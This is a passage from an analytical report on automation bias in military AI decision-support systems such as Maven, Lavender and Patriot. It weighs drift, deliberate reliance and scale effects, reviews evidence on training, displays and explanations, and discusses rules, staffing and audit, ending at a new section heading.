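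Milgram's participants took orders from a person, and this comparison varied their distance from the victim. An officer who approves a strike from a paper file is just as far from the victim as one who approves it on a screen. The interviews show what students thought about blame, which may differ from how they would act. To test the moral buffer directly, researchers would need to measure whether a recommendation makes officers feel less responsible for a strike, and whether those who feel less responsible approve more strikes.

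### Losing the alternative

An officer can reject a system's output with confidence only if someone can still do the work another way. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop judgement by using it, so repeatedly deferring to software prevents it from forming. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. They also cite research in which people accepted wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time. That cannot be a general rate, since the West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time.

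Loss of skill can be hard to detect because it makes reliance more reasonable. Suppose trained analysts classify 85% of vehicles correctly and the software 80%. After two years of approving the software's labels, the analysts are out of practice and classify only 70% correctly. They would now be right to defer to the software, and a test for automation bias would not detect a problem. But accuracy at the headquarters has fallen from 85% to 80%, and nobody there is skilled enough to notice.

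The Army shortened its Patriot training after 1991, and in the Gaza case the Israeli intelligence unit cut back on its Arabic specialists. Centcom also lost most of its civilian-harm specialists, but nothing public suggests that Maven prompted those cuts. In the ship case, more experienced analysts reportedly found the mistake, so at least some of the older skill remained.

### When practice becomes the rule

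Army Lieutenant Colonel Scott Snook coined the term "practical drift" for "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He developed the idea in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of the accident on 14 April 1994 in which two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board.

The written order required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other allied aircraft entered, but the helicopters had gone in first. They were also using the radio frequency and one of the identification codes meant for flights outside the zone. The fighter pilots, who believed no friendly helicopters were in the area, queried them electronically and did not get the replies they expected. The lead pilot then flew past and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters.

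Snook argues that people keep using a shortcut because it seems to work, and that repetition without an accident makes it legitimate. The danger comes when one group departs from a rule and another assumes that everyone still follows it.

Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the helicopters had an official exception to the rule about the sweep because they flew into the zone so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The commander also testified that staff had presented the choice of radio frequency to him as a safety measure, since the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. So some of what looked like gradual drift was an approved decision that had not reached everyone. The same could be true of Gaza, where outsiders have only the IDF's general rules and officers' memories of a broader permission.

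Snook's case also did not depend on a computer's recommendation. It is good evidence that everyday practice can displace a written rule, but weaker evidence that people come to defer to software.

Ingvild Bode, who co-wrote the review by Nadibaidze and colleagues, leads a project on how military practice changes norms, the shared standards of what is appropriate. She argues that as air defence crews worked with increasingly automated systems over decades, a smaller human role came to seem normal without much public debate. *How Organizations Slowly Change Over Time*, from the Schulich School of Business, describes a similar process in organisations generally, in which repeated deviations alter the practices that people associate with a role.

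Patriot's history fits Bode's argument well, because the manual made the automatic mode the default only after crews had used it in a war. The new mission against ballistic missiles could also explain the change. The other cases fit less well. Maven's promotion to a program of record did not authorize it to make decisions, and in Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, much of the loosening came after the sweeping approval. Rules can also reverse a practice, as happened in 2003 when the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire.

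Procedures can give authority to a number as well as to a system. One example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike typically needs approval from a more senior commander. Jessica Dorsey discusses this value in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. She argues that decision-support systems may worsen the risks of reducing judgements about civilian harm to numbers, because they add speed and scale.

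Suppose the cut-off is 15 expected civilian deaths and the software marks any strike with a lower estimate in green. The law still requires someone to ask whether 14 deaths would be excessive for this target. After hundreds of green marks, staff may assume that green means the deaths would not be excessive. The Israeli program that gave a green light to buildings with 25% or less of their usual population could have had this effect, though its results still went to a commander.

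### Other explanations

People who look for drift after an accident can usually find it. Dekker points out that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, so the departures may not have caused the accident. This objection applies to all four cases in the table, because investigators and reporters examined them only after people died or nearly did. Nobody has examined a headquarters that went through the same steps and struck only the right targets. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that changes in practice normally produce a "drift to success", as people learn how to handle uncertainty.

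Growing reliance on a system could be a justified response to its accuracy. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy has formally delegated this task to the computer, and its flight manual instructs pilots to try to stay "out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely.

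Mistakes come to light faster in carrier launches than in target recommendations. Everyone on deck can see whether an aircraft has flown, so the Navy can check its trust against thousands of results. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 provided a similar check on a smaller scale. The public record contains no comparable results for Lavender's ratings or for chatbots reading cargo manifests. Kahn does not claim that all reliance is justified, and she thinks that merely having a human in the loop creates a false sense of security.

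A second possibility is that commanders knowingly chose to rely on the systems. The evidence for this is strongest in Gaza, where officers said that accepting a 10% error rate was policy. The Army also chose to make automatic engagement the default for Patriot. If commanders knew the facts when they made these choices, they gave the recommendations their authority, and describing the process as drift could help them avoid responsibility.

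This explanation does not account for some of what people did in these cases. Centcom's staff received no known order saying that Maven would find stale records, and the readers of the ship report apparently did not know that they were relying on a chatbot. A commander can also make a deliberate decision on bad information, as when a general relaxes the checks because a staff officer has reported 100 successes when only ten have been verified. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency as distributed among people and networked machines in many locations, which helps explain why an investigator may find several partial choices but no single decision to rely on the software.

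Shereshevsky's worry about the sheer number of targets rests on a legal argument that he and Yuval Shany develop in an article in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy forces and military objects but does not require them. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone because attacking them seemed wrong or pointless, or because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. Decision-support systems increase that capacity, and so weaken the restraint on which the law has implicitly depended.

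In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If each strike killed one civilian on average, and a lawyer properly found each strike lawful, the yearly civilian toll would rise from 100 to about 18,000. Nobody in this example has over-trusted anything, so better calibrating officers' trust would not reduce the toll.

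Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical and leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software. The war in Gaza provides some evidence for both answers. The IDF's earlier shortage of targets suggests that capacity had limited its attacks, but commanders could also restrain attacks by lowering the number of civilian deaths allowed per strike.

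Among other responses, Shany and Shereshevsky consider a rule that would presume a software-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Dorsey's concern about numbers also applies to this rule, because staff could treat the threshold as the amount of harm they are allowed to cause. Shereshevsky adds that the rule would fail if it gave the defending side a reason to place its forces among civilians.

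### Telling the explanations apart

Records of how reviewers behave over several months could distinguish between these explanations, but the override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers reject) would not be enough by itself. Suppose a headquarters reviews 1,000 recommendations in its first month, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers reject 40 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones, so the override rate is 5%. In the sixth month, they reject 12 wrong recommendations and 3 right ones out of 1,000, so the rate has fallen to 1.5%.

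If the software still makes 50 mistakes a month, reviewers now catch 24% of them, down from 80%. But if the software has improved and now makes only 15, they still catch 80%.

| Explanation | Share of wrong recommendations rejected | Time spent on each review |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | Falls over months without a new order | Shortens gradually, even when the workload is steady |
| Commanders' choice | Falls soon after an order | Drops soon after an order |
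| Reliance justified by accuracy | Stays high | Shortens mainly for types of target with a good verified record |
| Harm from scale | Can stay high | Can stay the same while strikes multiply |

Reviews could get shorter for several reasons at once. A commander might order shorter reviews in March, and habit might shorten them further by June. Reviewers also get faster with practice, so a shorter review is not necessarily a worse one. Comparing weeks with similar workloads would help separate habit from pressure, and the dates of orders would show which changes commanders had made on purpose.

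The public accounts of these cases don't give override rates or review times month by month, and the experiments with soldiers were too short to measure how these change over that span. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that without privileged access it is difficult to identify a system's precise role in a particular use of force. An armed force with access to its own logs would still learn of some wrong strikes late or never. To get around this, it could plant known errors among the recommendations and remove them before anyone acted on them, much as Skitka and her colleagues did with the gauges.

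## Training and display design as safeguards

Armed forces can plant known errors in exercises as well as in live work, so that operators learn what a failure looks like before one matters. Kahn and colleagues note that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which urges them to train personnel "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". But in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Training may still make the resulting errors less frequent.

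### Experiencing a failure in training

It is easy to warn people that software can fail, but they may not act on the warning. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared such warnings with direct experience of failures in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process while doing several tasks at once, with software that raised an alarm and diagnosed the problem when a fault occurred. During training, some participants went through faults for which the software raised no alarm, while others were only told that it might fail.

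Participants who had experienced missed alarms became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the software's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and were no less likely to act on a wrong one. In earlier work from the same laboratory, trainees who had seen the software give wrong diagnoses checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. People seem to learn to doubt the function they have seen fail, rather than automation in general.

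An exercise in which the software mislabels a truck might do little to prepare staff for an out-of-date database entry or a false claim in a chatbot's summary. Trainers would have to include each kind of failure they want staff to catch, which is hard for kinds nobody has seen yet.

With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on commission errors. Suppose each group had 12 people, and six of those who were only warned followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with three of those who had experienced failures. That would halve the error rate, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

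Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied how automation bias develops as people gain experience with an aid. They found that failures affected behaviour more strongly than a run of correct advice did. A few well-chosen failures during training might therefore offset many uneventful hours.

Trainers could also include too many software errors in an exercise. If software is wrong once in 200 cases but once in five during training, trainees may greatly underestimate its reliability. Trainers could avoid this by telling them the true error rate afterwards, although the students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed its bad advice.

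These experiments tested people soon after training, so they do not show whether the effect would last through months of uneventful work. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency suggests that it would fade as correct outputs accumulated. If so, a single course before deployment would not be enough, and operators would need to keep encountering failures on duty. The West Point cadets' low error rate does not settle this question, because that study could not isolate the effect of training.

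### Accountability for accuracy

Someone who expects to justify a decision has a reason to look at the evidence first. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with students on a simulated flight task in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

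One explanation is that the experimenters' demand added little to the accountability pilots already felt. Airline pilots answer to a captain, an employer and a regulator, while students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody. If this is right, telling military officers that they are accountable may also change little, since they have heard it throughout their careers.

The link between feeling accountable and checking the instruments does not establish that the feeling caused pilots to check. The researchers found the link after the experiment and could not assign the feeling at random. Conscientious pilots might be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

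The student result suggests that it matters what people are accountable for. If a targeting officer's superiors count the targets she produces, she is accountable for output, and rejecting a doubtful target makes her figures worse. Holding her accountable for accuracy requires someone to find out later whether she was right, and nobody does this for many strikes.

### Reliability and confidence on the screen

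A display can also show users how much to trust an aid. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied this with student volunteers, who decided in a simulation whether to shoot at soldiers who might be friendly. An aid identified friendly soldiers by an electronic reply. If it received none, it indicated "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose equipment had failed. Participants who were told how reliable the aid was relied on the "unknown" signal more appropriately than those left to work it out.

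This is one of the few tests of a display remedy on a military task. But the researchers knew how reliable the signal was because they had set the proportion of friends and enemies, and that proportion changes in war. Suppose one friendly soldier in ten fails to reply. If half of 1,000 soldiers are enemies, 550 will show as "unknown", and 91% of those will be enemies. If only 50 are enemies, the same equipment will show 145 as "unknown", and 34% of those will be enemies.

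A reliability figure shown on a screen can become badly wrong when a unit moves to a place with a different ratio of friendly to hostile objects. The Patriot crews in 2003 would have needed a figure for Iraq, where friendly objects outnumbered hostile ones by about 4,000 to one. If 1% of those friendly aircraft had failed to answer an identification query, there would have been about 40 unidentified friendly aircraft for every hostile object.

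A display can instead show the system's confidence in each case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with American adults who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned money for accuracy. In one condition, they also saw the probability that the AI model GPT-4o gave to each statement being true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that about 80% of statements marked 80% were true.

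Participants were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's probability and 72.3% of the time with it. They did just as well, at 72.5%, when they saw one of only three values (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of the exact figure. This is useful to designers because an officer can learn what three levels mean more easily than a hundred.

The simpler display still showed a number. If a designer replaced "81%" with a green light, an officer could not tell that nearly one in five such cases would be wrong.

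### Evidence or a recommended action

Some designers would have the software show evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. The main support for this from a military task is a sensor-to-shooter simulation by Rovira and colleagues. When the software was usually right, its wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong information did.

Manzey and colleagues found otherwise when they compared three aids that took over different amounts of a process-control task, from diagnosing a fault to carrying out the repair. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three, regardless of how much the aid did. However, people who had used the more heavily automated aid did worse when they had to go back to working by hand.

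The two findings may be compatible. Even Manzey and colleagues' least automated aid produced a diagnosis, which is a conclusion, whereas a table of distances is not. On this reading, removing the "strike" button from a targeting display would help little if the display still labelled a man as a militant, because the label is what most needs checking.

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory kept the software's recommendation and added information about it. In their model of transparency, a display can show the software's goal, the reasoning behind its recommendation, and the predicted outcome, including the uncertainty of that prediction. Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested such displays in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles and chose between plans that the software proposed. They made better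 choices when the display showed more of this information, with no measurable rise in workload.

In another of the laboratory's experiments, reported in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), participants guided a convoy through a simulated area while watching for threats. Software suggested route changes and was right 66% of the time. Participants who saw its reasons rejected more of its bad suggestions than those who saw none. But a third group, which also saw further detail, performed worse and accepted more bad suggestions.

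The extra detail may have been ambiguous, so participants had to interpret it while doing their other tasks. When they couldn't tell what it meant, agreeing was the easiest response. A targeting display that combines 150 data inputs could have the same effect, although a simulated convoy is very different from a headquarters and the participants were not experienced soldiers.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

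If the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it, designers can have them form their own judgement before showing them the system's advice. Designers can also make people wait for the advice or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three measures in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people recruited online who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrate content. Participants whose display used one of these measures were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who simply saw a recommendation with an explanation.

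The display designs that reduced over-reliance most also received the worst ratings from users, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. Staff officers who find a step irritating will look for ways around it, such as entering the same initial judgement every time, and those who most need the step may gain least from it.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. In this small experiment, recording a finding first made the radiologists more attached to their own opinions but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

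Whether officers should record their own judgement before seeing the system's advice depends on how bad a wrong strike is compared with a missed target. Suppose that 90 of 100 recommendations are right. An officer who sees the advice first accepts 88 of the good recommendations and eight of the bad ones. If she records her own judgement first, she accepts 80 of the good ones and four of the bad. She avoids four wrong strikes but misses eight more valid targets. This is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than twice as bad as a missed target, as it surely is for most houses in a city. It might not be for a crew defending a base against missiles.

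An armed force that adopted this order would also need to give the officer evidence beyond the file that the software assembled to support its conclusion. If she had only that file, she would restate the software's conclusion in her own words rather than judge independently.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two further ways to slow people down at the right moment and encourage "critical trust". One is a "reflection machine", which prompts users to think about their decision, for instance by asking what evidence would change their mind. The other is to show users "defeaters", a term from philosophy for facts that count against a conclusion or the reasons for it. On a targeting screen, a defeater might be a note that the newest image of a building is seven years old. Jovchevski and colleagues support both proposals mainly by argument.

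The two tools probably suit different errors. A prompt to look again could help an officer who never opened the live video. An officer who has seen the stretchers and still believes the label seems more likely to benefit from a specific reason to doubt it than from another reminder to think.

Any prompt that appears on every case will become routine. An officer who answers "Have you checked the imagery?" 80 times a shift will soon answer without reading the question. A warning that appears only when something is wrong should hold attention better, but people may start to treat its absence as a sign that nothing is wrong, as some of Centcom's staff reportedly did with Maven.

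### Do explanations help?

Explanations are meant to help people judge whether the software's advice is well founded. The evidence that they do is mixed, and much of it is discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks that the people and the AI performed about equally well. The advice improved people's accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

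Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies from medicine, public administration and other fields in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*. They similarly concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve decisions. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Agarwal and colleagues also note that some studies found explanations had only a small overall effect on accuracy.

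*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much a correct answer paid. Explanations reduced over-reliance when reading one was much less work than solving the maze. They made little difference on easy mazes, because people could check the answer without help.

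This suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. An explanation is useful if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. Highlighting a route through a maze does this, since anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. Many explanations don't help in this way. For example, someone who reads that an AI rated a loan applicant as risky "because of income and age" still has no quick way to find out whether the rating is correct.

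An explanation attached to a target recommendation may not help an officer check it. For example, software might list the reasons for a man's high rating as frequent phone changes and membership in a messaging group with a known militant. This only repeats the indirect signs that produced the rating, which are true of many civilians. The officer may feel better informed without being better able to spot a mistake.

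If the software shows that a building's classification dates from before 2013, and puts the old image beside a recent one with a new wall and a painted playground, an operator can see the problem in seconds. A display without the date and the comparison would also count as an explanation in a procurement document, but it would not give her evidence that could prove the recommendation wrong.

This distinction may explain some of the conflict between studies. It fits the convoy experiment, where reasons helped until they became hard to interpret, and perhaps the Israeli experiments, where more detail removed participants' preference for human sources.

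### Automating the cases the software is sure about

A designer could divide the cases between people and software instead of helping people use the software better. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how to do this for their fact-checking task. They first measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's stated confidence, using 1,501 participants who each judged 30 statements.

When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people who saw that figure were right 62% of the time. Following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin, so people should decide those cases. When the AI gave a probability of 81%, following it would have been right 81% of the time, but people who saw the figure were right only about 79% of the time. In general, if the AI gives a probability *x*, the accuracy of following it is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The software should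 decide a case whenever that accuracy exceeds people's accuracy at the same *x*.

The two lines crossed at 33% and 69%, so the policy has the AI decide every statement it rates below 33% or above 69%. People decide the rest and can see the AI's probability when they do. Agarwal and colleagues then tested the policy on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
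| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people without its probability otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people with its probability otherwise | 74.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. Almost all of the gain came from assigning each case to either a person or the software, whichever was better at it, and hardly any came from the two working on a case together.

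When the AI was confident, participants followed it too little, even though they also showed a possible sign of complacency: they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it rated the statement 50% likely to be true. They seem to have followed the AI too little because they were overconfident in their own answers. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's figure properly would have added only 0.1.

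A person can therefore check too little and still under-use the software, by glancing at a statement, forming a hasty opinion and preferring it to the software's better-informed prediction. This behavior would have looked like over-trust if measured only by time spent, and like aversion if measured only by the number of disagreements. Professionals may differ, since Agarwal and colleagues' earlier work found that radiologists discounted the AI but were not overconfident in themselves.

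For sorting true statements from false ones, the policy is sensible. It transfers poorly to decisions about whom to attack, for several reasons.

The thresholds treat striking a civilian and missing a fighter as equally bad. If targeting software used them, it would approve a strike on a man rated 70% likely to be a fighter, and three in ten such strikes would hit someone else. Even if the designers raised the threshold to 90% to give civilian deaths more weight, one in ten strikes at that level would still be wrong. This is an objection to the numbers, since the method can weight the two mistakes differently, but someone would then have to specify how many missed fighters are as bad as one civilian death.

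The method also needs calibrated probabilities. The researchers could check calibration because they had 41,969 statements with known answers and could count how many were true at each level of the AI's confidence. No army has tens of thousands of verified cases of who was and was not a combatant in the place where it is fighting. The researchers note that designers can recalibrate when conditions shift slowly, but an enemy who learns what the software looks for can change his habits in a week.

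Confident mistakes in targeting may also be the hardest to catch. In the fact-checking task, people and the AI used largely separate information, and their unassisted judgements were only weakly correlated. In a headquarters, both may rely on the same database. If an old record lists a school as a naval base, any software that relies on the record would probably classify the school as a base with high confidence. The policy would then assign people to the doubtful cases instead of this one.

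Letting software approve strikes by itself would also raise all the legal problems of an autonomous weapon. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may want people to make the final decision in some fields. In those fields, they recommend showing the AI's probability in every case.

One half of the policy might be easier to adapt. Software could drop the names it rates least likely to be fighters, giving reviewers more time for the rest. Its mistakes would then be missed fighters rather than dead civilians. This could work for a list of suspects, where a missed name can come up again, but it would be dangerous in air defence, where a dropped track might be a missile.

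Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. By itself, it classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. Under the best policy, people would still decide 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. On tasks like this one, accuracy is becoming a weaker reason to keep a person involved. In targeting, the better reasons are that a person can look for evidence the software does not have and can answer for the decision.

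### Where each remedy has been tested

Almost all of this research took place in single sessions or soon after training. The median participant in Agarwal and colleagues' first experiment finished in 44 minutes. The table therefore shows each remedy's initial effect, and none of the results establishes that a remedy would still work after months of use.

| Remedy | Military task? | Who took part | Result |
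|---|---|---|---|
| Experiencing failures in training | No, process control | Civilians | Fewer errors, but only of the kind experienced |
| Accountability for accuracy | No, civil flight tasks | Students and airline pilots | Fewer errors among students, no significant effect on pilots |
| Stating the aid's reliability | Yes, combat identification | Civilians | More appropriate reliance |
| Stating confidence in each case | No, fact-checking | Civilians | Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3% |
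| Information without a recommendation | Yes, sensor-to-shooter | 18 volunteers | Less harm from errors when the software was usually right |
| Showing the software's reasons | Yes, convoy and unmanned vehicles | Civilians | Helped, but too much detail made convoy decisions worse |
| Showing more of the intelligence | Yes, strike approval | Israeli military personnel | Removed the preference for human sources, with no clear evidence on wrong strikes |
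| Judging first, or a forced pause | No, meals and X-rays | Civilians, including 19 veterinary radiologists | Less agreement with wrong advice, and with right advice among the radiologists |
| General explanations | No, mazes and other civilian tasks | Civilians | Helped when they made checking easier, otherwise often just raised acceptance |
| Automating confident cases | No, fact-checking | Civilians | Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.9% |

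## Rules, staffing and audit as safeguards

Training and good displays help an officer only if she has the time and evidence to check a recommendation, and her superiors control both. They decide how many targets she reviews in a shift, who keeps the database current and whether anyone investigates after a strike. Existing rules leave most of these choices open. The rules mainly concern weapons that can fire by themselves, or they require a person to approve the use of force.

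### Which systems the rules cover

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued that federal law still does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control.

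The directive applies less clearly to software that only recommends targets. The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover such software.

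The political declaration on military AI is broader. Its training provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, applies to anyone who may "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities", so it covers both the commander who signs a target list and the analyst who runs the software. The training should teach them a system's capabilities and limitations so they can make informed judgements and guard against automation bias. But the declaration is voluntary, and the provision sets no standard for judging whether the training has worked.

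In a provisional text of May 2025, a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons went beyond training and called for measures "to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias would require an armed force to measure how its staff behave. The group's subject is limited to autonomous weapons, but the UN General Assembly has begun a wider discussion of military AI, including informal exchanges in June 2026 for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing.

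Meanwhile, the Pentagon has pushed to adopt AI faster, both in its AI strategy of January 2026 and in Feinberg's memo on Maven in March.

Congress came closer to regulating decision support that year. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills with the two chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill. Section 1524 of the House draft would extend the directive to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. Section 1647 of the Senate draft covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require a review before fielding, tests in realistic conditions, a repository of failures, and training in questioning or overriding a system's output.

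None of this was law when Congress returned from its Thanksgiving break. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text.

The Senate's central requirement suits weapons better than systems that give advice. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", including the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Maven does not use force, so an officer who approved its targets without opening the files might still meet that part of the requirement. The officer would also have to be able to ensure compliance with the law and understand the context, which could support a stricter reading. But as Just Security points out, the proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

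### What a signature proves

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House, held a hearing on this problem on 16 September 2026. The hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Oliverio reported the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

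A single signed approval is almost no evidence that anyone read the file, because even a perfect reviewer approves most of what an accurate system recommends. A long unbroken run of approvals can suggest carelessness. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who catches every mistake has only about a 5% chance of approving 60 recommendations in a row.

A good reply is that approval still fixes responsibility and stops some errors. Just Security notes that command responsibility, state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility all continue to apply when armed forces use AI. Without a required approval, it would be harder to establish who should answer for a strike. An approval step also gives someone a chance to stop an operation. Officials cancelled the boarding of the Chinese ship because they checked the intelligence before the operation began, and an automatic process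 might not have paused for that check.

Both replies are right, but neither shows that a reviewer exercised judgement in a particular case. An officer who signs 80 targets in a shift may be legally responsible for all of them without having examined any. Under a rule that requires only her signature, she could also be blamed instead of the commander who demanded 80 decisions. Senator Adam Schiff's bill partly addresses this by requiring a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. If that commander also sets the pace, he has a reason to give reviewers time to check.

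### Qualifications and workload

Armed forces could require reviewers to prove that they can find errors before they are allowed to approve targets. The Senate's draft would require proficiency training, but according to Just Security, the bills give little guidance on how to assess the skills involved. The Patriot crews had qualified by completing set procedures, so a qualification can easily fail to test whether someone can find errors.

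A short test could be enough to separate good reviewers from poor ones. If examiners planted ten errors in a realistic set of files and required candidates to find at least eight, someone who usually catches nine errors in ten would pass about 93% of the time, and someone who catches half would pass about 5% of the time. The test would not show whether a reviewer stays alert six months later, so reviewers would have to repeat it, preferably without advance notice.

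The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reports that Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. The office did not report whether staff made fewer mistakes after the training.

Workload limits would address a cause of hasty approval that no qualification can remove. As an indication of the pace, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

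Striking 500 targets a day means striking about 21 an hour. If an independent check took one person an hour, 21 people would have to be checking at all times, which would require 42 people on 12-hour shifts. That is a small staff compared with the targeting cell of about 2,000 people whose output Maven's users reportedly matched. An hour may be too little for a difficult target, and people with the right skills are scarce, but a headquarters that can strike this many targets can probably find 42 people to check them.

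A cap on the number of files per reviewer seems more useful than a minimum review time, because staff can leave a file open for 12 minutes without reading it. The best support for a cap is indirect and comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiments, in which people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures well, while those who had other tasks did not. None of the Senate bills deals with the pace of operations, and Just Security observes that the American military tends to resist limits on it.

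### Independent checks and labels

Officials found the mistake in the ship episode by going back to the underlying data, and Maven's new re-review feature has reportedly caught some anomalies. Both examples support rechecking the data, but they are individual cases, and no outsider knows how many errors the same checks missed.

A check must also be able to delay a strike. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the attack on the Minab school. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so this may be wrong or incomplete. If the reporting is right, someone had noticed a reason for doubt, and adding a reviewer without the authority to hold the target might not have helped. A stronger rule would keep a target off the list until a named person had resolved any warning about it in writing.

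Red teams could supply some of the independence. In American military usage, a red team tests plans and assumptions from outside the group that made them, including from the enemy's point of view. In its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, the Pentagon called for red teams to help prevent mistaken target identification. The Army reopened a school to train them in 2023 but later stopped funding the instructors. The Joint Staff told the DoD Office of Inspector General that it had begun working with a centre at the University at Albany to find a replacement.

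Labels for machine-generated content would have helped the readers of the ship report, who apparently had no way to know that a chatbot had interpreted the manifest. Schiff's bill would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions. The effect of such labels on decisions is uncertain, because the source of the advice affected approvals in the Israeli experiments but made little difference in the aircraft experiments.

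A label reading "AI-assisted" will soon carry little information if analysts use AI for almost everything, from correcting a report's grammar to deciding what a ship is carrying. A better label would identify the claim that came from the software and state whether a person had checked it against the source. The ship report might then have read: "A chatbot inferred the purpose of the cargo. No analyst has confirmed this." Labelling each claim takes more work, and a hurried analyst could mark a claim as confirmed without checking it.

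### Logs, audits and permission that expires

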